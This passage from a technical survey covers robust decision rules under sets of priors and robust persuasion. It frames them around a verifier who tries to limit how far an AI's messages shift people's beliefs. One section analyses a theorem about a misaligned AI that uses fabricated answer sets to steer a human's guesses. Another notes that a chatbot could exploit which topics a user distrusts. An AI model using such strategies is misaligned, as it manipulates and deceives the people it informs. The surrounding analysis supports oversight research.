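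### How the choice depends on the rule

The other rules often disagree with Gamma-minimax about the first group of receivers:

| Rule | Priors 0.3 to 0.7 | Priors 0.01 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, with the midpoint as prior | full disclosure | silence |
| Ordinary minimax | report | report |
| Gamma-minimax | report | silence |
| Gamma-minimax regret | silence | silence |
| E-admissibility | silence or full disclosure | silence |

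Ordinary minimax does not use what the verifier knows about the sceptics, so it selects the report for them, with a worst loss of 0.38, even though the loss from silence would have been 0.20.

For the first group, silence has its largest regret, 0.10, at a prior of 0.5, where its loss is 0.50 and full disclosure's is 0.40. The largest regrets of the report (0.16) and full disclosure (0.26) are higher, and both occur at a prior of 0.3. Regret depends on which options are available, so *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) defines it relative to a menu. If the AI could not disclose the answer, the largest regret of silence would fall to 0.05, although the losses from silence would be the same. Some theorists regard this dependence as a defect. *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) argues instead that robust choice inherently depends on context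 and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

E-admissibility rejects the report, which Gamma-minimax selects, because the report is not best under any prior in the set. Silence is best for priors up to 0.44, and full disclosure is best from there to 0.56. A third rule, maximality, rejects a policy only if one alternative does better under every prior. It keeps all three policies here, because each does better than each of the others under at least one prior. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that when the credal set leaves out part of its boundary, such pairwise comparisons can fail to identify the policies that are best under some prior, even if the options include all mixtures.

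For the sceptics, silence beats both alternatives under every prior in the set. Every rule that uses the set therefore recommends it.

### Least favourable priors and saddle points

How could a verifier prove that no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss? The usual method relies on a least favourable prior. *Teaching decision theory proof strategies using a crowdsourcing problem* (2019) defines this as the prior under which even the best policy has the largest expected loss. Suppose a policy δ* and a prior π* in the set meet two conditions:

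- No policy has a smaller loss than δ* under π*.
- No prior in the set gives δ* a larger loss than π* does.

The pair is then a saddle point, and δ* is Gamma-minimax. Any other policy has at least as much loss as δ* under π*, so its worst loss can't be smaller than that of δ*. The second condition holds if δ* has the same loss under every prior.

In the example, the least favourable prior is 4/9, or about 0.44, along with its mirror image. Silence and full disclosure both cost 4/9 there, and the report costs more. Suppose the verifier lets the AI choose at random for each user, disclosing the answer with probability 5/9 and otherwise staying silent, and averages the two losses. For a prior *p* of at most 0.5, the average is

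5/9 × 0.8(1 − *p*) + 4/9 × *p* = 4/9

The prior cancels, and the same happens above 0.5. The random choice is therefore optimal, with a worst loss of 0.44 compared with 0.46 for the report. No weighting of receivers would make the report best on average, because its loss is always at least 0.45, while under any weighting either silence or full disclosure has an average loss of 0.44 or less.

However, a verifier who has to limit the largest shift can't average over the random choice. The users who hear the answer still move by up to 0.7, so for a receiver who starts at 0.3 the combined policy has a loss of 4/9 × 0.3 + 0.56 = 0.69. This is worse than any of the three original policies, which have no saddle point among them. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that the standard theorem guaranteeing such an equilibrium fails without randomised procedures and may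 also fail when there are infinitely many states.

Even without a saddle point, the least favourable prior gives a lower bound on the worst loss. Each of the three policies loses at least 0.44 under it, so none can have a smaller worst loss, and the report's worst loss is within 0.02 of this bound. For problems too large to solve by hand, *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) uses machine learning to find approximate solutions for credal sets defined by moment conditions.

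### Maxmin expected utility

Economists reached the same rule by starting from preferences. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) show that if someone's preferences between acts whose results depend on an unknown state satisfy a short list of axioms, they choose as if maximising the smallest expected utility over a closed, convex set of priors. This is Gamma-minimax with gains in place of losses.

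Most of the axioms are familiar from ordinary expected utility theory, such as the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. Two of them allow for caution:

- Uncertainty aversion. If someone is indifferent between two acts, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- Certainty-independence. Mixing two acts with the same guaranteed outcome never reverses the preference between them.

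Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red marbles and an unknown split of blue and yellow among the other 60, shows why mixing can help. A bet on blue might have no chance of winning, and neither might a bet on yellow, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them wins with probability 1/3 whatever the split. Mixing bets with a guaranteed outcome offers no such protection, so it doesn't change how the rule ranks them. The rule also prefers red to blue and "not red" to "not blue", a pair of choices that no single prior can explain. In the worst case, red wins with probability 1/3 and blue with probability 0, while "not red" wins with probability 2/3 and "not blue" with probability 1/3.

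The theorem gives a verifier a reason to think worst-case choice is coherent, but it doesn't specify which priors to guard against. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of priors from the chooser's preferences, not from evidence about anyone else's beliefs.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two ways to compare acts using a set of priors. One act is objectively better than another if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set, and subjectively better if its smallest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the other's. For the sceptics, silence is better in both senses. For receivers between 0.3 and 0.7, no policy is objectively better than another, so only the cautious, worst-case comparison favours the report.

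### When the best plan changes after the message

For a Bayesian with a single prior, the best plan made in advance is still best once the evidence arrives, but with a set of priors it may not be. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an example. Suppose someone must guess whether a claim is true, and knows that two-thirds of such claims are. They will first see one of two messages, but know nothing about how the messages relate to the truth.

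Before a message arrives, the best worst-case plan is to ignore it and guess "true", which is wrong one time in three. Once it has arrived, the probability that the claim is true could be anything from 0 to 1, because some admissible priors make the message proof that the claim is true and others make it proof that the claim is false. The best worst-case response is then to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. This happens whichever message arrives, so the person can foresee that they will abandon the original plan for a worse one. A verifier who recalculated an AI's policy after every exchange could make the same mistake.

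Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal as a confusion between two games. In both, a bookie tries to maximise the person's loss by choosing a distribution from the set. If the bookie must choose before the message arrives, guessing "true" is optimal both before and after the message. If the bookie can choose afterwards, tossing a coin is optimal at both points. A real receiver's prior is fixed before the AI says anything, as in the first game, so a verifier has reason to keep the original plan. The reversal doesn't affect a posterior ceiling, because a ceiling that holds for every prior and every message still holds after a message arrives.

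Another response is to allow only rectangular sets, which contain every combination of one member's probabilities for the messages with other members' beliefs after each message. Grünwald and Halpern prove that for rectangular sets, any policy that is optimal after the message is also optimal before it. The converse holds if every prior gives every message a positive probability. But the smallest rectangular set that contains the priors in their example is the set of all distributions, so adopting it would restore consistency but discard the knowledge that two-thirds of the claims are true.

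*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) shows how this can distort a decision. A policy's effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population differs from that by at most 1. The decision maker believes the effect in the target population is zero on average, so approving the policy has an expected loss of zero under every admissible prior. Suppose the decision maker instead sees data that are right with probability *p*, and assumes the worst prior after each result. The average loss from approval becomes 2*p* − 1, so approval looks worse as the data become more accurate.

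With perfect data, for example, the worst case is an effect of −3 after a bad result and 1 after a good one. No admissible prior allows both, because they average −1. Lim concludes that one should assume the worst prior after seeing the data only if the set restricts beliefs separately within each group of states that the data cannot tell apart. The belief about the average violates this condition because it links the two groups.

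Lim and Park propose criteria that are consistent by construction. The decision maker assigns a probability to each possible result, finds the worst-case loss after each, and averages these losses. This requires a single distribution over results, though not over the underlying states.

Grünwald and Halpern cite Teddy Seidenfeld for describing the same anomaly in 2004. Seidenfeld has worked with Schervish and colleagues on decision rules that include E-admissibility, which permits any choice that is best under at least one prior in the set. This rule never requires anyone to abandon a plan, because a plan that is best under some prior is still best after updating that prior on a message that has positive probability under it. In the example, guessing "true" remains permissible whichever message arrives, but guessing "false" becomes permissible too, and the rule doesn't determine which to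 choose.

### Objections to letting the worst prior decide

Under Gamma-minimax, a few extreme priors can determine the choice for everyone. If receivers' priors lie between 0.45 and 0.55, full disclosure has the smallest worst-case loss, 0.44. Widening the set to 0.3–0.7 changes the choice to the report, even if hardly anyone holds the added priors. If 99 percent of receivers have a prior of 0.5 and the rest have a prior of 0.3, the average loss is 0.40 under full disclosure and 0.45 under the report, but a verifier who uses Gamma-minimax still picks the report.

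The prior that determines the choice may also be one that the data have made no longer credible. Lim and Park discuss an example from the economist Jörg Stoye, which uses minimax regret with no restriction on priors. In a trial, 550 of 1,000 patients recover on one treatment and 99 of 100 on another. The minimax-regret rule compares 1,000 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 50 with 100 × (0.99 − 0.5) = 49 and chooses the treatment with the 55 percent recovery rate. Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior in this problem assumes that the two recovery rates differ by about 0.023. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019. Lim and Park suggest finding the least favourable prior behind any worst-case recommendation and asking whether anyone should act on that prior after seeing the data.

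Grünwald and Halpern reply that worst-case choice is less pessimistic than its reputation, because it often matches the Bayes choice under the maximum-entropy prior, the most evenly spread prior in the set. The two choices differ in the three-policy example, where the most even prior is 0.5. Full disclosure is the best policy under that prior, but Gamma-minimax selects the report.

A verifier can instead restrict the set to plausible priors. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* starts from a benchmark prior and includes every prior within a chosen radius of it in Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a benchmark of 0.5, a radius of 0.005 gives priors from about 0.45 to 0.55, and a radius of 0.08 gives priors from about 0.3 to 0.7. The choice changes from full disclosure to the report at a radius of about 0.012, so the verifier would have to justify the radius quite precisely.

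Critics also object that a sharp boundary is artificial, since it gives full weight to a prior just inside the set and ignores one just outside. If the verifier softens the boundary by giving each prior a probability, the problem becomes an ordinary Bayesian one. Grünwald and Halpern answer that some boundaries are sharp, as when the rules of a game make an event impossible. But people's starting beliefs seldom have such boundaries.

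As a compromise, Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give each prior a weight that reflects its significance and choose the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. The weights are not probabilities and need not add up to one. Evidence can change them, so a prior that predicted the evidence badly counts for less.

Suppose the only possible priors are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and that 0.5 has a weight of 1 while the other two have a smaller weight *w*. The largest weighted regrets are then 0.10 for silence, 0.26*w* for full disclosure, and the larger of 0.16*w* and 0.05 for the report.

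| Weight on priors of 0.3 and 0.7 | Silence | Full disclosure | 75 percent report | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.16 | silence |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.08 | report |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | full disclosure |

Each policy is best for some value of *w*, so weighting the priors takes account of how plausible they are, which Gamma-minimax does not. But it doesn't protect receivers to whom the verifier gives little weight. At a weight of 0.1, the verifier chooses full disclosure, and a receiver who starts at 0.3 can still move by 70 percentage points.

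## Persuasion designed for receivers with unknown priors

Economists have applied worst-case rules to persuasion in a field called robust information design. The sender looks for a signalling policy that does well whatever the receiver's prior is. In most of this work the senders are human, such as prosecutors and sellers, and none of it limits how far a belief can move. It matters to a verifier because it shows how much persuasive power a sender keeps without knowing the receiver's prior.

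### Two states: designing for the sceptic

Suppose the prosecutor from the courtroom example knows only that the judge's prior probability of guilt is between 0.2 and 0.4. The judge still convicts if her posterior is at least 0.5. Kosterina (2022) points out in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* that with two states, the lowest prior is always the worst for the sender because it leads to the lowest posterior after any message.

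The prosecutor can therefore design his investigation as if the judge's prior were 0.2, which means a false-alarm rate of 1/4. If 20 of every 100 defendants are guilty, the judge convicts all of them, along with 20 of the 80 innocent ones. A judge with a higher prior follows the same message, so the prosecutor can guarantee convictions in 40 percent of cases.

### Many states: spreading the recommendation

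With three states, no single prior is worst for every policy. In an example from Kosterina, the state is 0, 1 or 2, and the receiver acts if its expected value under her beliefs is at least 1.6. She gives state 2 a probability of one half, and puts the other half entirely on state 0 or entirely on state 1. If the sender recommends action in states 1 and 2, the worst receiver is the one who puts that other half on state 1, but if the sender recommends it in states 0 and 2, the worst is the one who puts it on state 0. The sender can persuade both by recommending action always in state 2, two-thirds of the time in state 1, and a quarter of the time in state 0.

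Kosterina's general model has a continuous range of states. The sender always wants the receiver to act, and the receiver acts if the expected state reaches a threshold. The receiver's prior comes from a contamination class, so it follows a base prior except for a share η of the probability, which could lie anywhere. The sender has a separate prior, commits to a policy, and assumes that the receiver has the prior in the class that is worst for that policy.

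For example, suppose a product's quality lies between 0 and 9, and a buyer buys if they expect at least 6. The seller knows that the buyer gives at least 40 percent probability to a quality of 9, but not where the other 60 percent lies. The seller always recommends a product of quality 9, which contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to the buyer's expected gain from following the recommendation. If the buyer puts the other 60 percent on some quality *w* below 6, the expected loss is

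0.6 × chance of recommending quality *w* × (6 − *w*)

The buyer follows the recommendation as long as this loss is at most 1.2, so the seller can recommend a product of quality *w* with probability at most 2/(6 − *w*). The seller doesn't know which *w* the buyer has in mind, so the limit must hold for every *w*. Recommending each quality as often as the limit allows gives the most sales, so the best policy is to recommend a useless product (*w* = 0) a third of the time and any product of quality 4 or more every time.

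The graph of this policy is a hyperbola. Kosterina proves that the best policy in the general model has the same form. It always recommends action above the threshold. Below it, wherever the policy recommends action at all, the chance of doing so is

*c* ÷ (threshold − state), or 1 if that is smaller

for some constant *c*. A sender who knows the receiver's prior, and shares it, does something quite different. That sender picks a cut-off, recommends action in every state above it and never does so below it.

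The table compares these policies when the buyer and seller both give 40 percent probability to a quality of 9 and spread the rest evenly between 0 and 6. In the last column, the seller knows only that the buyer gives a quality of 9 at least 20 percent probability.

| | Prior known | At least 40 percent on 9 | At least 20 percent on 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recommending quality 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
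| Chance of recommending quality 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Chance of recommending quality 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Share of products sold | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Buyer's average gain, in quality points | 0 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

The seller who knows the prior recommends everything with a quality above about 1.1, which leaves the buyer no better off than if they never bought anything. The buyer gains more when the seller knows less about the prior.

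### Which states the sender gives up on

In the seller's example, the base prior gives no probability to qualities below 6, so the stray 60 percent can lie anywhere in that range. The seller gains nothing by refusing to recommend a particular quality, because the stray probability could lie on another.

The choice is harder when the base prior does give probability to bad states. Suppose every admissible receiver gives one bad state a probability of at least 0.1, and gives all bad states together at most 0.5. If the sender never recommends action in that state, at most 0.4 remains on the others, so the sender can recommend action in those more often. The sender then loses any chance of persuading the receiver in the abandoned state. Kosterina shows that an importance index settles the matter:

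importance = sender's probability of the state ÷ (base probability × distance below the threshold)

Below the threshold, the best policy recommends action with positive probability in states whose index exceeds some cut-off and never in the others. A state's index is higher if the sender thinks the state likely, if the base prior gives it little probability, and if the receiver would lose little by acting in it. For instance, if the threshold is 6 and the sender and the base prior each treat qualities of 2 and 5 as equally likely, then 5 has four times the index of 2, because it is 1 point below the threshold while 2 is 4 points below.

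As η grows, so that the sender knows less, the cut-off falls. The sender recommends action in more states, but with a lower probability in each. Adding states hurts the receiver, who does not want to act in any of them, while lowering the probabilities helps. If the policy already recommends action in every state with some probability, no states can be added and only the probabilities fall, so the receiver gains, as in the seller's example.

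Otherwise the receiver can lose. Suppose a product is good (quality 7), mediocre (3) or useless (0), and the buyer still needs an expected quality of 6. The base prior assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the seller's prior assigns them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

- With η = 0.1, the best policy recommends mediocre products 63 percent of the time and useless ones never. A buyer who holds the base prior gains 0.21 points on average.
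- With η = 0.2, it recommends mediocre products 16 percent of the time and useless ones 8 percent. The same buyer gains only 0.12 points, and the seller expects to sell slightly less too.

Kosterina concludes that a sender's ignorance can hurt both sides. In a courtroom, for example, a judge may sometimes convict completely innocent defendants, which would not happen if the prosecutor knew her prior and held the same one. Even so, the judge does better against an ignorant prosecutor than against one who knows her prior exactly, because the informed prosecutor leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting. She does best against a prosecutor who knows almost nothing about her prior and so rarely recommends a conviction she would disagree with. Kosterina suggests waiting to tell prosecutors which judge will hear a case. Similarly, *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* finds that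 some receivers who stick too closely to their priors are better off when the sender knows how strong this bias is, while others are worse off.

### Regret when the prior could be anything

If the set contains every possible prior, the sender's worst-case payoff is zero under every policy. In the worst case, the judge is certain of innocence from the start, and no investigation can persuade her. Maximising the worst-case payoff therefore gives a prosecutor no reason to prefer one policy to another. Researchers either limit the set, as Kosterina does, or change the goal. In *Persuasion without Priors* (Parakhonyak and Sobolev, 2025), the sender minimises the largest regret, which is the gap between the sender's payoff and what a sender who knew the receiver's prior would get.

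In their two-state model, a single number describes the receiver, which they call her optimism. For a judge, it is the highest false-alarm rate at which she still follows the message "convict". It is 3/7 for a judge who starts at 0.3 and convicts at 0.5. The prosecutor can go wrong in two ways:

- If his false-alarm rate is below her optimism, he misses some convictions of innocent defendants. His regret is the share of innocent defendants times the difference.
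- If his rate is above her optimism, she never convicts anyone. His regret is every conviction that an informed prosecutor would have won.

Any fixed rate risks one error or the other, so the best policy is to choose the rate at random. The largest regret depends on what the prosecutor knows, on a scale where 1 means losing a conviction in every case. It is zero if he knows the judge's optimism, even if he doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, because the best false-alarm rate depends only on the judge. If he knows the share of guilty defendants but nothing about the judge, his largest regret is at most 1/*e*, or about 0.37. The same limit applies if he knows her threshold for conviction and knows that her prior is accurate, but not what it is. If he knows none of this, the limit is the omega constant, about 0.57, the number Ω that satisfies Ω*e*^Ω = 1.

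Regret is highest in the last case because the worst combinations pair a sceptical judge with mostly guilty defendants, or a trusting judge with mostly innocent ones. Knowing either how many defendants are guilty or that the judge's prior is accurate rules out such pairings.

Parakhonyak and Sobolev also examine how often the sender lies by recommending action in the bad state. This rate falls and then rises as the sender becomes less certain about the receiver. Their formulas give the following results for a prosecutor who knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and that the judge's threshold for convicting is 0.5.

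| Judge's prior | Largest regret | Average false-alarm rate | Strongest likelihood ratio for guilt | Largest rise in any judge's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| known to be 0.3 | 0 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.21 |
| between 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 4 | 0.33 |
| could be anything | 0.37 | 0.47 | 10.3 | 0.53 |

When the prosecutor is a little unsure, he becomes more careful, because a rate slightly too high would lose him every conviction. In the second row he uses the cautious rate of 1/4 about half the time. When he is very unsure, catering to the most sceptical judges would lose him too many convictions from the others, so he gives up on the most sceptical and takes more risks with the rest.

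The last two columns treat the random choice as an equivalent single policy with many messages, each recommending conviction to judges whose prior exceeds a stated level. The messages meant for sceptics have to be the most convincing, and any judge might receive one. So the prosecutor's strongest message moves beliefs further as he becomes less certain about the judge's prior, even in the second row, where he lies less often on average.

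When there are many states, a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior can do almost as badly as possible. Suppose there are 10,000 bad states and one good one. The receiver's prior makes 100 of the bad states "cursed", meaning that she refuses to act if the policy recommends action in even one of them. A sender who knows her prior leaves those 100 out and persuades her in the other 99 percent of states. A sender who doesn't know it and recommends action in just 500 randomly chosen bad states has less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding every cursed one. Parakhonyak and Sobolev prove that the largest regret approaches 1 as the number of states grows, even if the sender knows how likely each state really is.

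They consider this result less worrying than it looks, because real certification schemes rarely fail a product for landing on one of 100 arbitrary values. If both the informed and the uninformed sender must use a pass mark, recommending action above some level and not below it, the limit of 1/*e* applies again. But a chatbot's messages need not follow a pass mark. An AI that knows which topics a particular user distrusts could avoid them, so knowing the user's prior may help it much more than the two-state model suggests.

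### Private information, preferences and leaks

In *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Hu and Weng, 2018), everyone knows the judge's original prior, but the sender doesn't know what the judge may have privately learned since. If she could have learned anything at all, full disclosure is the best worst-case policy, because the sender can never do better against a judge who already knows the truth. If her private belief must lie close to the original prior, the sender can do almost as well as if she had learned nothing, but needs a slightly more convincing message than under the standard best policy. That policy leaves her exactly indifferent between verdicts, so a slight drop in her belief changes the verdict.

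Dworczak and Pavan (2022) note in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* that several policies may tie for the best worst case. Their sender picks whichever of these does best if things go as expected. In their example, half of all defendants are innocent, a quarter have committed a misdemeanour and a quarter a felony. The judge convicts if she is at least two-thirds sure of guilt, and gives the maximum sentence if a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour.

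If nobody else gives evidence, the prosecutor does best by labelling all the guilty defendants and half the innocent ones "guilty", which leaves the judge exactly two-thirds sure that a defendant with that label is guilty. A hostile witness could then expose a few of the felonies. The share of truly guilty defendants among the rest of those labelled "guilty" would fall just below two-thirds, and the judge would acquit them all. Dworczak and Pavan's prosecutor instead clears every innocent defendant and does not say which crime the others committed. The worst a witness can do is reveal the crime, so this policy is as safe as full disclosure, and it wins longer sentences than full disclosure if no witness appears.

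Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, derive this kind of caution from axioms about the sender's preferences, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler did for worst-case choice in general. Their sender expects that the receiver may observe something more informative than the chosen policy, and judges each policy by the worst case among these possibilities.

The sender may also be slightly wrong about what the receiver wants. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* gives the example of a recruiter who is almost indifferent between offering a qualified candidate a short contract and a long one. If the recruiter breaks ties in the candidate's favour, full disclosure leads to a long contract half the time. If the recruiter very slightly prefers the short contract, no policy leads to a long one. But the paper proves that for almost all payoffs, a small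 error about the receiver's preferences does the sender little harm, whether the sender maximises the worst-case payoff or minimises regret.

Other papers also give guarantees that persuasion will succeed, but for a narrower set of receivers. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021) considers voters with different ideological positions, and Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, allows only priors consistent with how similar people have acted. Jia, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Persuasion by Parts*, construct a single policy for senders who have to rely on several sources, each reporting on one part of the state. It guarantees a certain level of success with every receiver who is more likely to act when the news is better, even if the sender doesn't know how much good news each one needs.

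### The sender's worst case and the verifier's

The prosecutor plans for the most sceptical judge in the set, while the verifier plans for the one who is easiest to persuade. The table shows how three fixed policies, each the best for one known prior, perform when the prior lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The results hold if each judge's prior matches the true share of guilty defendants.

| False-alarm rate | Convictions, prior 0.2 | Convictions, prior 0.3 | Convictions, prior 0.4 | Highest posterior |
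|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 0.73 |
| 3/7 | 0% | 60% | 66% | 0.61 |
| 2/3 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0.50 |

The first row shows the cautious policy, which guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40 percent. A verifier who has confirmed that the prosecutor uses this policy can certify that the rate never exceeds 55 percent. A prosecutor who knows that the judge's prior is 0.4 can raise the false-alarm rate to 2/3 and reach a conviction rate of 80 percent. If the verifier can't rule that out, 80 percent is the lowest limit they can certify.

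The prosecutor can reach 80 percent without knowing the prior if he correctly guesses that it is 0.4, though he wins nothing if he is wrong. Withholding information about the receiver from the sender, as Kosterina suggests for judges, prevents the sender from tailoring messages reliably, but a lucky guess can still succeed. To set an upper limit, the verifier has to constrain the policy itself.

The two guarantees also depend on opposite ends of the set. When a judge's prior *p* is at most 0.5, a prosecutor who knows it can win convictions in a fraction 2*p* of cases. For priors between *a* and *b*, the prosecutor can therefore guarantee a conviction rate of 2*a*, while the verifier can guarantee only that the rate won't exceed 2*b*. Adding judges with a prior of 0.5 would leave the prosecutor's guarantee at 40 percent but raise the verifier's limit to 100 percent.

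A verifier who limits posteriors will rank the policies differently from one who limits convictions. The cautious policy produces the highest posterior, 0.73, because a message strong enough to persuade a sceptical judge takes a less sceptical one well past the threshold. The policy with a false-alarm rate of 2/3 never takes any of these judges above 0.5. A verifier who set a posterior ceiling of 0.6 would therefore reject the cautious policy and accept the other. Yet where the judge's prior is 0.4, the cautious policy leads to 15 innocent people being convicted out of every 100 defendants, and the other leads to 40.

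This happens because the sender cares only whether the judge convicts, and a tailored message moves her belief just far enough for her to do so. A verifier worried about harmful decisions should limit how often the AI changes decisions, or the resulting loss, as well as how far it moves the posterior.

### A misaligned AI and a cap for every prior

The theorem by Yachbes and Tardos mentioned at the start concerns a misaligned AI that knows the answers to *n* yes-or-no questions and wants a human to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the human would get *R*₀ right on average from the prior alone, then under any policy that is optimal for the AI the human gets at most

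(*n* + *R*₀)/2

The proof has two steps. First, the AI's success limits the human's. A "yes" guess always counts for the AI, but it counts for the human only if it is right, so their scores on each fact add up to at most 1 if the answer is "no" and 2 if it is "yes". Averaged over the prior, their total scores add up to at most *n* plus the expected number of facts whose answer is "yes".

Second, the AI can always get a certain number of "yes" guesses from the human. For example, it can draw a second, fictitious set of answers at random from the shared prior and tell the human that one of the two sets is the truth, without saying which. The human then considers both equally likely and is willing to guess "yes" on any fact where at least one set has a "yes". Suppose there are ten facts, each with a 0.3 probability of being a "yes". Unaided, the human would get 7 right on average. With the two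 sets, the human guesses "yes" on each fact with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, or on 5.1 facts on average. Only 3 facts are a "yes" on average, so at least 2.1 guesses are wrong and the human's score is at most 7.9, which is lower than the general cap of 8.5.

Since *R*₀ is at least *n*/2, the human's score can never rise by more than half. Yachbes and Tardos don't know whether it can rise that much. In their best example, with six facts, the AI's policy raises the human's score from 3.1 to 3.9, an increase of about 26 percent.

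The increase is smaller when the facts are nearly independent. If every combination of answers has at least 90 percent of the probability it would have under independence, the AI can raise the score by at most a tenth of *n*, or one extra correct answer in ten.

The cap limits the human's gain, but the human's beliefs can still change a lot. If the human considers a single fact 1 percent likely, the AI does best by saying "yes" whenever the fact is true, and when it is false, just often enough that a "yes" leaves the human at even odds. Hearing "yes" then raises the human's belief by 49 percentage points. The human's chance of guessing correctly is 99 percent with or without the AI, so the gain is zero.

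The theorem also measures accuracy by the shared prior, so it doesn't cover a human whose prior is mistaken. If the ten facts in the earlier example, each with a prior of 0.3, are independent, the AI's best policy is now to say "yes" to every true fact and to 3/7 of the false ones. By the shared prior, the human gets 7 right on average, as many as without the AI. But if the prior is wrong and all ten facts are false, the human gets only about 5.7 right by listening to the AI, and would have got all ten right by ignoring it. If all ten are true, the human gets all ten right, which is above the cap of 8.5.

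## Where the set of priors could come from

The examples so far used an assumed range for the judge's prior, such as 0.2 to 0.4. A verifier who relies on such a range needs evidence that real receivers' priors fall inside it. The top of the range matters most for a ceiling on the posterior. To get this evidence, the verifier can ask people what they believe, study their decisions, or work backwards from what they believe after hearing a message.

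### Asking people

A survey can ask for a single probability, or for the lowest and highest values that a person finds plausible. Small errors in the answers can matter a great deal when the probabilities are low. Suppose a message has a likelihood ratio of 9, and someone who reports a prior of 1 percent really holds one of 3 percent. The verifier expects a posterior of 8 percent, but the person reaches 22 percent. A whole-number scale from 0 to 100 introduces similar errors through rounding. An answer of 0 could mean any prior up to 0.5 percent, and a message with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise a prior of 0.5 percent to 33 percent.

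Betting gives people a reason to answer carefully. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if a proposition is true. If someone would pay at most 20 cents for the ticket but would not sell it for less than 35 cents, the verifier can read their belief as the interval from 0.20 to 0.35. Walley interprets lower and upper probabilities as prices of this kind in his theory of imprecise probabilities. But the gap between the prices may also come from a dislike of risk or a suspicion that whoever offers the bet knows more.

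Someone also has to be able to settle the bet, which rules out many topics on which an AI might sway people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had a language model argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". They note that accuracy is difficult to reward when a claim has no correct answer. They also warn that repeatedly asking people for their beliefs can change how they behave, and may encourage them to keep their answers stable.

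### Inferring priors from decisions

Decisions are easier to observe than beliefs, but they are consistent with a wide range of priors. Rosenthal gives the example of a prosecutor who knows only that a judge convicts 40 percent of defendants. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and her prior matches the true share of guilty defendants. The prosecutor does not know what evidence the judge heard in past cases.

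Of the defendants she convicted, between 50 and 100 percent must have been guilty. Of those she acquitted, between 0 and 50 percent were. Therefore

lowest prior = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2

highest prior = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

The lowest prior fits a history in which prosecutors won as many convictions as they could, and the highest fits one in which they sought as many acquittals as they could. For a judge who convicts a share α of defendants and needs a posterior of at least *c* to do so, the prior lies between *c*α and α + *c*(1 − α). When *c* is 0.5, changing the conviction rate shifts this range, but its width stays at 50 percentage points.

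The prosecutor can still guarantee the court's past rate of 40 percent by using the same cautious policy, which suits a prior of 0.2.

The verifier gets no useful guarantee from the same data. A judge with a prior of 0.7 convicts everyone even if the prosecutor says nothing, so the verifier can't certify that the conviction rate will stay below 100 percent. A lower past conviction rate wouldn't help, because the highest possible prior, α + *c*(1 − α), is never less than *c*. If the verifier also learns that the judge acquits when she hears no evidence, it can conclude that her prior is below 0.5. But her prior could be just below 0.5, and a prosecutor who knew that could win almost every case.

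The range of priors is more useful for limiting a judge's final belief, provided the verifier can also limit the likelihood ratio. If no message has a likelihood ratio above 2, a judge whose prior is at most 0.7 can't end up above about 0.82.

Observed decisions also narrow the set of priors more when the options are more finely graded. In another of Rosenthal's examples, the receiver chooses among three actions, which suit posteriors below 1/2, between 1/2 and 2/3, and above 2/3. If receivers take each action a third of the time, the prior lies between 0.39 and 0.72. This range is 33 points wide, which is the average width of the three posterior ranges. Records of how much money people invest would therefore narrow the set more than records of whether they invest at all.

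With three or more states, even the sender loses the guarantee. Suppose a product is seriously flawed, slightly flawed or good, and a buyer loses 2, loses 1 or gains 1 by buying it. Half of past customers bought. Two of the priors that fit this record are:

| | Seriously flawed | Slightly flawed | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prior | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second prior | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Under the first prior, the seller does best by recommending everything except seriously flawed products. Under the second, the same policy means recommending every product, so buyers learn nothing and refuse to buy. Rosenthal proves that when there are two actions and at least three states, no policy guarantees the sender the rate in the data, unless that rate is 0 or 100 percent. The sender can recover the guarantee by learning how likely each bad state is.

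### How a sender can learn the prior

A sender who can experiment learns much more than Rosenthal's sender, who only looks at past decisions. Li and Lin (2025) study such a sender in *Information Design with Unknown Prior*. Their sender, which could be a new dating platform, deals with a long series of receivers. The platform announces a signalling policy to each new receiver, sends a message, observes what the receiver does and adjusts the policy for the next one.

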